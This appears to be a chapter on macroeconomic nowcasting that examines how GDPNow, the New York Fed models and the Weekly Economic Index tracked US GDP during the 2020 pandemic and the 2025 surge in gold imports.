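The benefit of early data is temporary. In the example, the survey improves the nowcast substantially until the employment figure arrives, and very little afterwards. This probably helps explain why surveys caused 21% of the movements in the New York Fed's reconstructed nowcasts in 2017–19, compared with 14% for labour-market data. Bańbura and colleagues found a more extreme case in the last quarter of 2008. The official GDP figure for the previous quarter, published about a month into the target quarter, barely reduced their model's uncertainty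 because earlier monthly releases had already made it redundant.

More frequent data help even if they arrive no earlier, because they show how output changed within the quarter. Suppose a statistical office published output for all three months of a quarter on the same day as GDP. If monthly output had been 100, 90 and 80, output would start the next quarter 11% below the quarterly average of 90. If it had been 80, 90 and 100, the average would be the same, but output would start the next quarter 11% above it. The same carry-over appeared in 2008, when industrial production for September moved the fourth-quarter nowcast more than any other release. September is in the third quarter, but its growth has a weight of 2/9 in fourth-quarter growth.

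Using more frequent data brings diminishing returns. Adding daily and weekly series to the monthly ones did not noticeably improve the factor model's accuracy in 1995–2010. In late 2008, the news from daily financial data was sizeable, but it pushed the nowcast up one day and down the next. Another study from the period, by Andreou, Ghysels and Kourtellos, found a sizeable benefit from daily financial data. It used many more financial series, but it also converted monthly surveys and employment data to quarterly figures. This lost much of the advantage of the monthly data and may have made the daily data look more useful.

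Broader coverage matters most when different parts of the economy stop moving together. A daily survey of factories would be early and frequent but would provide little information about restaurants. Before the pandemic, such narrow coverage was rarely a serious problem. Bańbura and colleagues report that adding sector-level data to the headline series hardly improved nowcasts, as one would expect if sectors mostly rise and fall together. Coverage mattered more in 2020 because services fell unusually far.

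The three benefits are hard to measure separately using past forecasts. The factor model with 24 series was more accurate than a version with only GDP, industrial production, income, retail sales and employment, and its developers credit the surveys. But the small version also left out housing, trade and orders, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of surveys. Isolating it would still not separate the benefit of timing from that of coverage, because surveys differ from the other series in both.

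### GDPNow and the gold imports of 2025

Early data on the wrong part of the economy can make a nowcast worse. This happened in 2025 to GDPNow, a model that the Atlanta Fed economist Pat Higgins developed in 2011 and that the bank has published since 2014. Higgins (2014) describes it as a combination of bridge equations and a factor model. As the Atlanta Fed's *Adjustments for Gold Imports and Exports in Standard GDPNow Model* (2025) sets out, it works in five steps:

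1. It estimates one common factor from 126 monthly series.
2. It uses that factor and each series' own past to forecast the months that are still missing.
3. Bridge equations convert the monthly data into growth in the components of GDP.
4. For most components other than consumer spending, it averages this result with a forecast from a quarterly vector autoregression.
5. It combines 13 components into GDP with the same method that BEA uses.

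The pandemic had already exposed a weakness in the first step. GDPNow used to replace any value more than ten interquartile ranges from the median of its series (the interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the data). The rule sensibly guarded against freak values, but in March 2020 it classified the jump in unemployment benefit claims as an outlier. The Atlanta Fed removed the rule with the nowcast of 30 April 2020.

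The problem in 2025 was in the treatment of imports. GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and exports, less imports:

GDP = C + I + G + X − M

The GDP formula subtracts imports only because its spending categories include foreign goods. If an American buys a foreign phone for $1,000, consumption and imports both rise by $1,000 and GDP stays the same. BEA's *Net Exports of Goods and Services* explains that gold held as a store of wealth, such as gold bars, does not count as consumption or investment in the accounts. Subtracting imports of this gold would therefore reduce GDP by its price, even though production had not changed. To avoid this, BEA replaces the trade figures for gold with an adjustment, which according to FXStreet (2026) is domestic gold production minus industrial use.

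GDPNow made no such correction, and in most quarters this hardly mattered. Then owners began moving gold into the US before possible tariffs. Monthly gold imports, normally $1–4 billion, rose to $13.2 billion in December 2024 and $32.6 billion in January 2025. The nowcast for the first quarter fell from +2.3% to −1.5% on 28 February, when the model took in the advance trade report for January (Pendered, *GDPNow*, 2025). The contribution of net exports dropped from −0.41 to −3.70 percentage points, which accounts for 3.3 points of the 3.8-point fall (Calculated Risk, *A Comment on GDPNow*, 2025).

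The news was real, because imports had far exceeded the model's forecast, but the weight applied to it was suited to ordinary imports, and the correct weight for investment gold is zero. A change the Atlanta Fed made from January 2023 had probably made the error larger. It altered the averaging in the fourth step, mainly to give monthly data more influence on net exports of goods.

The advance report groups gold bars with all other industrial supplies and materials, so no one could separate the gold. Even the full trade report of 6 March was confusing, because the gold category in its main tables excludes more highly manufactured forms of gold, and the bars were listed under "finished metal shapes". Only a more detailed BEA table, published later that morning, moved them to gold. Swiss export statistics had shown the surge earlier, with $17.2 billion of gold going to the US in January, but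 the Atlanta Fed chose not to use data from outside the US government.

From 6 March the bank published a second nowcast, which left gold out of exports and imports. The earlier April figures come from investingLive's *Atlanta FedGDPNow moves to -2.8% from -3.7% last* (2025), and the final ones from the Atlanta Fed (2025).

| Date in 2025 | Standard GDPNow | Gold-adjusted GDPNow |
|---|---|---|
| Week before 28 February | +2.3 | nearly the same |
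| 28 February | −1.5 | – |
| 1 April | −3.7 | −1.4 |
| 3 April | −2.8 | −0.8 |
| 29 April (final) | −2.7 | −1.5 |
| Error against the advance estimate of −0.3 | +2.4 | +1.2 |

*Nowcasts of annualised US growth in 2025 Q1, %, and errors in percentage points.*

The official figure in BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, 1st Quarter 2025 (Advance Estimate)* (2025) was −0.3%. BEA revised it to −0.2% in the second estimate and −0.5% in the third, which does not affect the comparison much.

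The gap between the two nowcasts was smaller than the gold imports alone would suggest. The Atlanta Fed (2025) calculated that if March imports had matched the average of January and February, gold imports would have been $22.2 billion a month above their fourth-quarter level. That is about $266 billion a year, or 0.9% of GDP, and losing 0.9% of GDP in one quarter lowers annualized growth by about 3.6 percentage points. The actual gap in late April was a little more than half that. The model's implicit forecast for March included less gold, and averaging with the quarterly forecast limited the effect of the monthly trade data.

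Removing gold halved the final error to 1.2 points, still more than twice GDPNow's average final error of 0.51 points in 2014–19. The main cause was inventories. Companies had also rushed to import ordinary goods, especially medicines and computers, before the tariffs. Goods that a company imports and stores should raise inventories by as much as they raise imports, leaving GDP unchanged. The monthly data captured the imports better than the inventories. The contribution of inventories was 0.30 points in both versions of GDPNow, compared with 2.25 points in BEA's estimate. BEA had raised its March estimate to account for the imports, and substituting its wholesale figures would have added 0.84 points to the nowcast. BEA also removed a rise in imports of silver bars, which the gold adjustment did not cover.

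A forecast that growth would stay at the previous quarter's rate, which BEA put at +2.4%, missed by 2.7 percentage points, only slightly more than the standard GDPNow with its 126 monthly series. A zero-growth forecast missed by 0.3 points, although that was luck. Professional forecasters surveyed in April expected growth of between zero and 1%, which was also closer than the standard model's forecast.

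The Atlanta Fed reports an average error of 0.65 percentage points for GDPNow's final nowcasts from 2021 to early 2025. That average uses the gold-adjusted nowcast for the last of the 17 quarters. It would be about 0.72 with the standard nowcast, which was the official version until the day the GDP figure came out.

On 30 April the gold-adjusted model became the standard one. The industrial supplies figure in the advance trade report may include gold, so the model now uses a forecast in its place until the full report arrives about a week later.

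## How monthly data moved the US nowcasts of 2020

Monthly data moved nowcasts far more in 2020 than gold imports did in 2025. In early May 2020, a single employment report moved one model's estimate of second-quarter growth to about −31% and another's to −143%.

Two sets of nowcasts come from models that ran at the time. The New York Fed published its original Staff Nowcast weekly from April 2016 to September 2021, and stopped publishing it because the pandemic data had become too volatile for the model. The Atlanta Fed updated GDPNow after each major data release, without judgmental adjustment. Almuzara and colleagues reconstructed a third set using the New York Fed's 2023 model. That model's design benefits from hindsight, because nobody in April 2020 could have known when to switch off its COVID factor.

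### The second quarter, release by release

Siliverstovs notes that the original New York Fed nowcasts of early March did not indicate a severe recession. His mean squared forecast errors imply that the nowcast for the second quarter was about +1% in mid-March and about zero on 10 April. Nearly all the monthly data available by 10 April described February and March.

The first figures for April came from surveys of manufacturers in New York State and around Philadelphia. The original nowcast fell to about −8% in the week they appeared. The reconstruction had already fallen from +1.4% to −2.2% at the start of April, when re-estimation added the COVID factor. The surveys lowered it further, to −16.4%.

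GDPNow's first nowcast for the quarter, on 30 April, was −12.1%. The Atlanta Fed (2020) lists the later updates and the data behind each one. Surveys, car sales and trade figures had lowered the nowcast to −17.6% by 5 May, still higher than most private forecasts.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics published its employment report for April, *The Employment Situation* (2020), on 8 May. It showed that payrolls fell by 20.5 million and the unemployment rate rose from 4.4% to 14.7%. In February, payrolls had grown by a quarter of a million. On the day of the release, GDPNow fell to −34.9% and the original New York Fed nowcast fell to about −31%. Both were within roughly 2 points of the advance estimate of −32.9%, published twelve weeks later.

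| Date in 2020 | Main new data | Original New York Fed nowcast | GDPNow | 2023 model, reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April | – | ≈ 0 | – | −2.2 |
| 17 April | April manufacturing surveys | ≈ −8 | – | −16.4 |
| 1 May | National manufacturing survey | ≈ −9 | −16.6 | ≈ −16 |
| 8 May | April employment | ≈ −31 | −34.9 | −143.1 |
| 15 May | April retail sales, industrial production | ≈ −31 | −42.8 | −105.4 |
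| 29 May | April consumer spending | −35.5 | −51.2 | – |
| 5 June | May employment | ≈ −25 | −49.1 | – |
| 26 June | May consumer spending | −16.3 | −39.5 | – |
| End of July | June trade and inventories | −13.7 | −32.1 | −36.4 |

*Nowcasts of annualised US growth in 2020 Q2, %. The advance estimate was −32.9%. For the original nowcast, ≈ marks values implied by Siliverstovs's MSFEs.*

After 8 May, GDPNow moved away from the outcome for almost four weeks. Data on retail sales and industrial production lowered it by 7.6 points on 15 May, and the figures for April consumer spending contributed most to a fall of 10.8 points on 29 May. It reached its lowest point, −53.8%, on 4 June. This was 20.9 points too low, so the error was no smaller than that of the first nowcast, which had been 20.8 points too high five weeks earlier.

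The data for May and June raised GDPNow's nowcast. The May employment report added 4.7 points, and on 26 June better spending figures raised the nowcast from −46.6% to −39.5% (Fortune, 2020). It was −36.8% on 1 July and −35.2% a few days later, according to FXStreet's *Atlanta Fed forecasts 35.2% GDP contraction in the second quarter* (2020). The final nowcast, on 29 July, was −32.1%. investingLive's *The final tracking estimate from the Atlanta Fed* gives the consensus of economists as −34.8%. GDPNow was off by only 0.8 points, but it had stood at −34.3% two days earlier (Xinhua, 2020), and the last revision came from new data on inventories.

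The original New York Fed nowcast ended much further from the outcome. It was −35.5% on 29 May (FXStreet's *NY Fed's GDP Nowcast for Q2 2020 falls to -35.5%* (2020)) but rose by about 10 points in the following week. By 26 June it was −16.3%, after what the bank called positive surprises in manufacturing and consumer spending (FXStreet's *NY Fed's GDP Nowcast for Q2 2020 improves to -16.3%* (2020)). The last published value was −13.7%, which the bank repeated in its report of 31 July, one day after BEA announced −32.9% (FXStreet's *NY Fed's GDP Nowcast for Q3 2020 rises to 16.8%* (2020)). The Money Illusion's *Nowcast bleg* (2020) asked whether the repeated value was a forecast of how BEA would revise its figure.

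Siliverstovs found that the original nowcast was closest to the outcome 7 to 12 weeks before the advance estimate and then became less accurate. Its accuracy in May was probably partly luck, because it used hard data for only one month of the quarter. By the end of July it used employment and production figures for all three months, yet it was 19 points too high.

Professional forecasters also did well in the middle of the quarter. The median forecast in the Philadelphia Fed's *Second Quarter 2020 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2020) was −32.2%, compared with +2.1% three months earlier. But forecasters disagreed widely. The Atlanta Fed (2020) reports that in another survey that May, the gap between the ten highest and ten lowest forecasts for the quarter was wider than the range of quarterly US growth since 1983.

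### The nowcast of −143.1%

The reconstruction fell from about −16% to −143.1% with the April labour-market data. No economy can shrink at that rate, because an annualised rate of −100% would already mean that output had disappeared. The model adds up the effects of different series without imposing this limit, so a large enough surprise can push the nowcast below −100%. If −143.1% is read as four times a quarterly change, it implies that output fell by 36% in one quarter, which is a compounded annual rate of −83%.

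The surprise was large only relative to the model's prediction. Moeller reports in *U.S. Nonfarm Payrolls Decline Record 20.5 million* that economists had expected a loss of 22.75 million jobs, slightly worse than the official figure. The model's prediction came from past data and a few surveys, so nearly the whole loss counted as news.

A normal weight on payrolls can produce a fall this large, as a rough calculation shows. If payrolls alone had caused the fall of about 127 points, each million lost jobs would have lowered the nowcast by about 6 points. At that rate, payrolls 100,000 below expectations would lower it by 0.6 points, which would hardly attract attention in an ordinary month. Unemployment and private payroll data also contributed, so the true weight on official payrolls was probably smaller.

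(The New York Fed's account of the episode gives the job loss as 20.2 million and says that unemployment jumped "to 10.3 percent". The 10.3 was the increase in percentage points. BLS later revised the job loss to 20.7 million.)

A week later the nowcast was −105.4%. The improvement came partly from a better manufacturing survey and partly from revisions to how far the model discounts extreme figures, or outliers. The May labour data caused another large rise in early June. Further outlier revisions then brought the nowcast to its final value of −36.4% (−36.6% in the text of the same paper). Some of the nowcast's recovery therefore came from changes in how the model treated old data rather than from new information about the economy.

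Labour-market data moved the reconstruction most in this period. They account for 42% of its movements from 2014 to 2022 but only 14% in 2017–19 and 19% in 2021–22, so the high overall share must come mainly from 2020.

The model's error bands were much too narrow. After re-estimation in April, the band that should contain the outcome with 68% probability was 6.5 points wide. A month later the nowcast was 110 points from the eventual figure. At the end of July the band was 2.8 points wide, and even the final, fairly accurate nowcast missed by 3.5 points. Almuzara and colleagues describe the model's handling of these surprises as a sign of its flexibility. That is fair for the final nowcast, but a policymaker would have had to ignore the model in mid-May.

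### The rebound in the third quarter

The May labour data, released in early June, also raised the reconstructed nowcast for the third quarter from −54.1% to +38.0%, almost four weeks before that quarter began. Payrolls had grown by 2.5 million (BLS, 2020), which reversed only about an eighth of the April loss. But the model uses monthly changes, and the change had gone from a record fall to a rise. May growth has a small direct weight in third-quarter growth. The larger effect would have come from projecting the recovery into June and July, whose growth has more weight.

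The nowcast peaked at +51.0% on 2 July after good private payroll figures. Re-estimation cut it to +27.0%, and disappointing retail sales, surveys and industrial production lowered it further. Labour data in August and September reversed part of the decline, and the nowcast ended at +24.9%, 8.2 percentage points below the advance estimate of +33.1%. The June nowcast of +38.0% was closer, missing by 4.9 points. The final band was only 2.7 points wide, so the outcome fell far outside it.

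The models in use at the time were slower to show the rebound. On 12 June, the original New York Fed nowcast for the third quarter was still −12.5% (Calculated Risk, 2020, *Q2 GDP Forecasts*). Two weeks later it was +1.5%, and by the end of July it was +16.8%. It then stopped rising, and in mid-September it was 14.3%, while GDPNow was at 32.0% (Calculated Risk, 2020, *Q3 GDP Forecasts*).

GDPNow had also started low. It rose from 11.9% on 31 July to 19.6% on 3 August, mostly because of a strong manufacturing survey (ForexLive's *2nd quarter GDP came in at --32.9%* (2020)). It had reached 26.2% by 14 August (Virginia Tech's report on the wood products industry (2020)) and was 35.3% on 20 October, nine days before the advance estimate (ForexLive's *There are lots of caveats to the modeled data*).

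Axios (2020) attributed the gap between the two banks' nowcasts to how they weighted the data. GDPNow responded strongly to business surveys, while the New York model gave more weight to foreign trade, which was weak. In October, users had some reason to trust GDPNow's higher nowcast, since Econbrowser (2020) noted that GDPNow normally deserved more weight three weeks before the release. That advice was based on a bank's 2019 study, and nobody knew whether it still applied.

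Professional forecasters underestimated the rebound too. In May their median forecast for the third quarter was +10.6%, and they put the chance of another fall in output at 44%. By August the median had risen to +19.1% and the chance of a fall had dropped to 12%, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2020 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2020). On 18 June, Goldman Sachs forecast −33% for the second quarter and +33% for the third, as Calculated Risk (2020) reported, and both were almost exactly right. Merrill Lynch forecast −35% and +20% on the same day. With so many banks publishing forecasts, one was likely to come close, so Goldman's accuracy is weak evidence of what the data could support in June.

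The reconstruction was much more accurate than the original New York Fed nowcasts on growth in each quarter, but its error in the level of third-quarter output was about as large, in the opposite direction. If first-quarter output is set at 100, the advance estimates imply a third-quarter level of 97.2. The original nowcasts of −13.7% for the second quarter and +14.3% for the third imply 99.7, because the model underestimated both the fall and the recovery. The reconstruction's −36.4% and +24.9% imply 94.4, because it overestimated the fall and underestimated the recovery.

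### The first quarter, when the shock came too late

Monthly data helped much less in the first quarter of 2020. The day before BEA reported a fall of 4.8%, the reconstruction still showed growth of 0.6%, so the zero-growth forecast was closer. Siliverstovs's MSFEs imply that the original New York Fed nowcast ended at about −0.5%. GDPNow ended at −1.0%, and its error of 3.8 percentage points was its largest for a final nowcast since it went live in 2014.

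Data on the last weeks of March, when the collapse began, arrived last. According to the Atlanta Fed, the main cause of GDPNow's error was consumer spending on services, which fell 9.5% in March. When the bank made its final nowcast, the only March figures it had for services covered electricity, gas and restaurant meals. If the model had forecast the rest of services correctly, it would have slightly overstated the fall in consumer spending.

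If services spending is unchanged in the other months, a 9.5% fall in March lowers the quarterly total by about 3.2%, or 12% at an annual rate. The lack of March services data was enough to make the nowcast inaccurate.

The employment report for March arrived in time, but its payroll survey, like the household survey, covered too little of the shutdown. BLS counts people as employed in the payroll survey if they received pay for any part of the pay period that includes the 12th of the month. It first reported a loss of 701,000 jobs, then revised this to 881,000 in May and 1.4 million in June, after the GDP figure was out.

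Private forecasters, who could also follow the news and weekly or daily series such as restaurant bookings, came closer. The *Wall Street Journal*'s survey in early April had a consensus of −3.3%, and a CNBC survey shortly before the release had −5.3%. The New York Fed had also just introduced its Weekly Economic Index, although it was not an estimate of quarterly growth. BEA had to use private card data to estimate part of March spending on health care and recreation, so the official figure also depended on data that the models did not have.

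### Final nowcasts and the benchmarks

The table compares the nowcasts for all four quarters with the advance estimates. For the models that ran at the time, the last two columns use the latest nowcasts on record here, some of them made weeks before the final ones, so these models' RMSFEs are only rough. The Survey of Professional Forecasters takes place in the middle of each quarter. Its first- and fourth-quarter medians come from the Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2020 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2020) and *Fourth Quarter 2020 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2020).

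| Nowcast | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | RMSFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Advance estimate* | −4.8 | −32.9 | +33.1 | +4.0 | |
| 2023 model, reconstructed | +0.6 (−5.4) | −36.4 (+3.5) | +24.9 (+8.2) | +3.4 (+0.6) | 5.2 |
| GDPNow | −1.0 (−3.8) | −32.1 (−0.8) | +35.3 (−2.2) | +11.1 (−7.1) | about 4 |
| Original New York Fed nowcast | ≈ −0.5 (−4.3) | −13.7 (−19.2) | +14.3 (+18.8) | +5.3 (−1.3) | about 14 |
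| Professional forecasters | +1.7 (−6.5) | −32.2 (−0.7) | +19.1 (+14.0) | +4.0 (0.0) | 7.7 |
| Zero growth | 0.0 (−4.8) | 0.0 (−32.9) | 0.0 (+33.1) | 0.0 (+4.0) | 23.5 |
| No change in growth | +2.1 (−6.9) | −5.0 (−27.9) | −31.4 (+64.5) | +33.4 (−29.4) | 38.2 |

*Annualised US growth in 2020, %, with errors in brackets, in percentage points. GDPNow is from 20 October for Q3 and 1 December for Q4. The original New York Fed nowcast is from 18 September for both.*

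The reconstruction had an RMSFE of 5.2 points, less than a quarter of the zero-growth forecast's and about a seventh of the no-change forecast's. The fitted trend, the most accurate simple benchmark that year, had an RMSFE of 18.5 points on later data. Nearly all of the improvement came from the second and third quarters. In the first quarter, the reconstruction was less accurate than the zero-growth forecast.

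The score depends heavily on when the nowcast is taken. With the early-May nowcast of −143.1% for the second quarter, the reconstruction's RMSFE for the year would be 55 points, well above that of the no-change forecast.

Hindsight explains some of the gap between the two New York Fed models, but a model could beat the benchmarks without it. GDPNow ran live, without a COVID factor, and its error in the second quarter was less than a percentage point. It was less reliable later in the year. On 1 December, its nowcast for fourth-quarter growth was 11.1% (ForexLive, *Atlanta Fed GDPNow estimate for 4Q growth ticks up to 11.1%*). Growth was in fact close to normal again, and a constant forecast of 2.3% missed by only 1.7 points. Higgins (2021), in *How Has GDPNow Performed during the Pandemic?*, concluded that GDPNow had matched or beaten the consensus for much of the third quarter but was more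 erratic in the fourth. According to the Atlanta Fed (2022), the accuracy of professional forecasters about 75 days before each release deteriorated roughly as much during the pandemic as GDPNow's did.

### Sign first, size later

The early monthly data were most useful for showing the direction of growth. By 17 April, fifteen weeks before the advance estimate, both New York Fed models put second-quarter growth well below zero, at −8% and −16.4%. These nowcasts were still far too high, but their squared errors were 43% and 75% lower than that of the zero-growth forecast. Only part of this improvement can be credited to the data, because the stay-at-home orders already pointed to a fall.

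With hard data for April alone, the nowcasts of the fall in GDP still ranged from about −31% to −143%. GDPNow was about 2 points from the outcome on 8 May, but by 4 June it had fallen almost 19 points further. It came back to within 4 points of the outcome only at the beginning of July, after the May spending figures. For the third quarter, it came within 5 points of the outcome at the end of August, when ForexLive (2020) reported it at 28.9%, two months before the official figure.

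## What weekly and daily data added

The April 2020 employment report, the first broad official data for that month, came out on 8 May. By then the US Labor Department had published seven weekly counts of unemployment claims since the lockdowns began. The first, on 26 March, showed about 2.9 million new claims for the week ending 21 March, and no earlier weekly count had passed a million.

A figure like that clearly shows the direction of growth but is hard to translate into GDP. The Weekly Economic Index, which the New York Fed first published on 30 March 2020, combines claims with nine other series and expresses the result in units of GDP growth.

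### How the Weekly Economic Index works

*Measuring Real Activity Using a Weekly Economic Index* (Lewis, Mertens and colleagues, 2020) describes the index mainly as a weekly gauge of activity, with GDP nowcasting as a secondary use.

| Series | Days after the week ends | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer confidence | 0 | 0.23 |
| Steel production | 2 | 0.36 |
| Same-store retail sales | 3 | 0.28 |
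| Fuel sales | 4 | 0.22 |
| Railroad traffic | 4 | 0.34 |
| Electricity output | 4 | 0.12 |
| New unemployment claims | 5 | −0.37 |
| Tax withheld from wages | 5 | 0.30 |
| Temporary staffing | 10 | 0.40 |
| Continuing unemployment claims | 12 | −0.41 |

*The ten series of the Weekly Economic Index. An appendix to the paper has the weights for railroads and electricity the other way round.*

Each series is expressed as the change from the same week a year earlier, which removes most of the seasonal pattern. Two series are supplied as yearly percentage changes, and the economists calculate the other eight as differences in logarithms. They then standardise each series by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that claims and steel are in comparable units.

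The next step is to take the first principal component. This is the weighted sum of the ten series that varies as much as possible, given that the squared weights add up to one:

P = a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + … + a₁₀z₁₀

Here z is a standardised series and a is its weight. A series that usually moves with the others gets a large weight. The component accounts for about 55% of the total variation in the ten series. Lewis and colleagues estimated the weights on data from January 2008 to February 2020, so the pandemic did not affect them.

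Finally, they scale the component with a regression of four-quarter GDP growth on its quarterly average:

Index = α + γP

If the index is at −5%, a full quarter of such weeks would on average leave GDP 5% lower than a year earlier.

The series arrive at different times, so the index for each week has four versions. The first comes after three days and uses only retail sales, steel and consumer confidence. Five more series arrive by the fifth day, the staffing index by the tenth and continuing claims by the twelfth. Until all the series are available, a regression on those that have arrived and the previous two weeks' index values replaces the missing information.

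In 2020, later versions of the index were not always closer to the final one. From late March to early August, the root mean squared error against the final index was 1.39 percentage points for the three-day version, 0.48 for the five-day version and 0.72 for the ten-day version. The ten-day version added the staffing index, which was recovering faster than the rest, before continuing claims could offset it. The ten-day figure for one week appeared on the same day as the three-day figure for the next, and the older week often looked better. Liberty Street Economics (2020), the New York Fed's blog, warned that this could look like a new downturn.

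### The collapse, week by week

The index fell from +1.07% in the week ending 14 March to −3.31% a week later. Unemployment claims, consumer confidence and fuel sales pulled it down, while retail sales surged because people stocked up. In the week ending 28 March, new claims reached 6.0 million and the index fell to −7.04%, well below its low of −3.93% in the 2008–09 recession. It fell to −9.01% in the first week of April and reached its low of −11.45% in the week ending 25 April.

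The recovery began the following week, as states started to reopen, and lasted eleven weeks. In the week ending 18 July, the index slipped from −6.96% to −7.60% as rising infections led several states to pause or reverse their reopening. By 8 August it was −6.07%. Quarterly GDP combines the weeks from July to September into one number, so it could not have shown this interruption.

These values come from the September 2020 version of the paper and differ slightly from those first published. Lewis, Mertens and Stock (2020) put the week ending 28 March at −6.19% in *U.S. Economic Activity During the Early Weeks of the SARS-Cov-2 Outbreak*. Lewis and colleagues put the week ending 4 April at −8.89% in a later version.

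Later revisions changed the index much more. FRED's July 2026 copy of *Weekly Economic Index (Lewis-Mertens-Stock)* shows −8.09% for the week ending 25 April 2020 and −8.11% for the week after. BEA's revisions to GDP since 2020 may explain part of the change, because the index's scaling depends on GDP. The index's performance as a nowcast therefore has to be measured with the values published in 2020.

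### From yearly to quarterly growth

The index tracks growth over four quarters, but the headline GDP figure is for one. Lewis and colleagues convert between them in two ways. The first uses the fact that growth over a year is the combined growth of its four quarters:

1 + W/100 = [(1 + g)(1 + g₋₁)(1 + g₋₂)(1 + g₋₃)]^(1/4)

W is the average of the index over the target quarter, g is annualised growth in that quarter, written as a fraction, and the other three terms are official growth rates for the quarters before it. In the second quarter of 2020, W was −9.77 and the latest official rates were −5.0%, 2.1% and 2.1%. That gives

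(1 + g)^(1/4) = 0.9023 / (0.950 × 1.021 × 1.021)^(1/4) = 0.9045

and 0.9045 raised to the fourth power is 0.669, a fall of 33.1%. This nowcast of −33.10% was available 16 days after the quarter ended, two weeks before BEA's advance estimate of −32.90%. For the first quarter, the same conversion gave −5.44%, compared with −4.96% in the official data of August 2020. The monthly models had missed most of that fall.

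The second conversion relies less on past GDP figures. When four-quarter growth changes from one quarter to the next, the change equals growth in the new quarter minus growth in the quarter that drops out:

(1 + g)^(1/4) = 1 + (W − W₋₁)/100 + d₋₄

where W₋₁ is the index for the previous quarter and d₋₄ is growth in the same quarter a year earlier, as a logarithmic change that is not annualised. For the second quarter it gave −32.69%, also very close. For the first quarter it gave only −2.51%, about half the actual fall.

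The two results for the first quarter differ because the second conversion also uses the index for the previous quarter, which was too low. In the fourth quarter of 2019, the index averaged 1.54%, while GDP was 2.34% higher than a year earlier. This 0.8-point error made the drop in early 2020 look 0.8 points too small, or about 3 points at an annual rate. The first conversion avoided this error, so the index's success in the first quarter depended partly on the choice of formula.

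| Quarter | Index, average | First conversion | Second conversion | Advance estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 Q1 | +2.00 | −1.60 | +0.04 | +3.17 |
| 2019 Q2 | +1.91 | −0.97 | +3.13 | +2.06 |
| 2019 Q3 | +1.64 | −0.71 | +1.83 | +1.92 |
| 2019 Q4 | +1.54 | −1.03 | +0.70 | +2.08 |
| 2020 Q1 | +0.15 | −5.44 | −2.51 | −4.78 |
| 2020 Q2 | −9.77 | −33.10 | −32.69 | −32.90 |
| 2020 Q3 | −5.96 | +17.15 | +18.91 | +33.10 |

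*The index as a nowcast of US growth, %. The last three columns are annualised quarterly rates.*

The first conversion showed output shrinking in every quarter of 2019, although the economy grew steadily that year. The official growth rates available at the time for 2018 and early 2019 were too high, and the formula calculates the latest quarter's growth as a remainder. With the revised rates, the result for the first quarter of 2019 changes from −1.60% to +1.85%.

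Over 2010–19, the two conversions had RMSFEs of 2.37 and 2.32 percentage points against the latest GDP data, compared with 1.33 for BEA's advance estimates. A constant forecast of 2.3% had an RMSFE of about 1.5 over nearly the same years, although that calculation uses a later data vintage and an average that nobody knew in advance. In calm times, the index was probably a worse guide to quarterly growth than a constant forecast. It did much better on four-quarter growth, with an RMSFE of 0.70 points compared with 0.56 for the advance estimates. Converting the index to a quarterly annual rate multiplies its errors by about four.

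The index was most valuable in April 2020. In the middle of that month, its reading for the week ending 4 April was −8.89%. A forecaster who assumed that the whole quarter would look like that week, and used the index's own estimate for the first quarter, would have got about −30% from the first conversion. The original New York Fed nowcast was about −8% at the time, and the April employment report was still three weeks away. But the assumption worked partly by luck, because the index fell further and then recovered, which left its average for the quarter close to its early April level. The same calculation using the low of −11.45% would have given −38%.

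The index's accuracy for the second quarter also depended on using logarithms. A thirtyfold rise in claims is an increase of 2,900%, but only 340 in hundredths of a natural logarithm. When Lewis and colleagues used percentage changes for all the series, with almost the same weights, the index fell about four times as far. They had chosen logarithms before the collapse, as standard practice, and fixed the design with the reading for 28 March, so hindsight doesn't explain the accuracy. But percentage changes would also have been an ordinary choice, and the index would then have greatly overstated the downturn.

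### The rebound it missed

The index did much worse in the third quarter of 2020. *High Frequency Data and a Weekly Economic Index During the Pandemic* (Lewis, Mertens and colleagues, 2021) reports that it averaged −5.96%, when GDP was only 2.9% lower than a year earlier. The two conversions of the index to GDP growth gave 17.15% and 18.91%, against an advance estimate of 33.1%. The original New York Fed nowcast missed by even more.

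Over the first three quarters of 2020, the RMSFE was 9.2 percentage points for the first conversion, 8.3 for the second, and 27.1 for a forecast of zero growth. The second conversion thus had a lower error than the first over the three quarters, although it looked worse in the first half of the year. GDPNow's RMSFE was about 2.6 on its last recorded nowcasts. In the March 2021 revision of their paper, Lewis and colleagues describe the index's performance as weaker in the second half of the year as a whole.

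They attribute the miss to the difficulty of capturing government stimulus. This is plausible because four of the index's ten series measure the labour market and only one measures consumer spending directly. Stimulus payments raised household incomes while unemployment was still high, and people spent more on goods from the summer.

Comparing each week with the same week a year earlier also meant that growth in 2021 could look strong while activity was still below its pre-pandemic level. If activity falls from 100 to 90 and recovers to 98 a year later, the yearly change is +9%, but activity is still 2% below where it started. The index peaked at 10.56% in May 2021, according to Trading Economics' *Weekly Economic Index*. The Dallas Fed, which also publishes the index, therefore calculated an alternative that compares each week with February 2020.

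### Card payments, phones, searches and electricity

The index omits many of the data sources that became popular in 2020. Stock (2020), one of its developers, required each series to measure real activity, arrive quickly, have a long history and a stable definition, and carry a useful signal. He noted that these criteria exclude "very many interesting series".

| Data | Speed | History | Seasonality | Selection |
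|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card spending | Daily | Often short | Holidays and paydays, hard to estimate from a few years | One firm's customers, who change over time |
| Mobility | Daily | Mostly from 2020 | No normal year for comparison | Phone users; movement is not output |
| Internet searches | Weekly or monthly | From 2004 | Long enough to estimate | Researchers choose the search terms |
| Electricity use | Daily or weekly | From 2004 or earlier | Strong effects of weather | Homes as well as businesses |

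It is hard to know how much weight to give a series with a short history, and even a few years of data may not be enough if those years were calm. When Lewis and colleagues estimated their index only on data from 2015 to February 2020, it explained 30% of the variation in the ten series, compared with 62% for 2008–14. The weight on retail sales dropped to about zero. The series move together mainly in recessions, so researchers could not tell from a data source that began in 2015 how it would behave in one.

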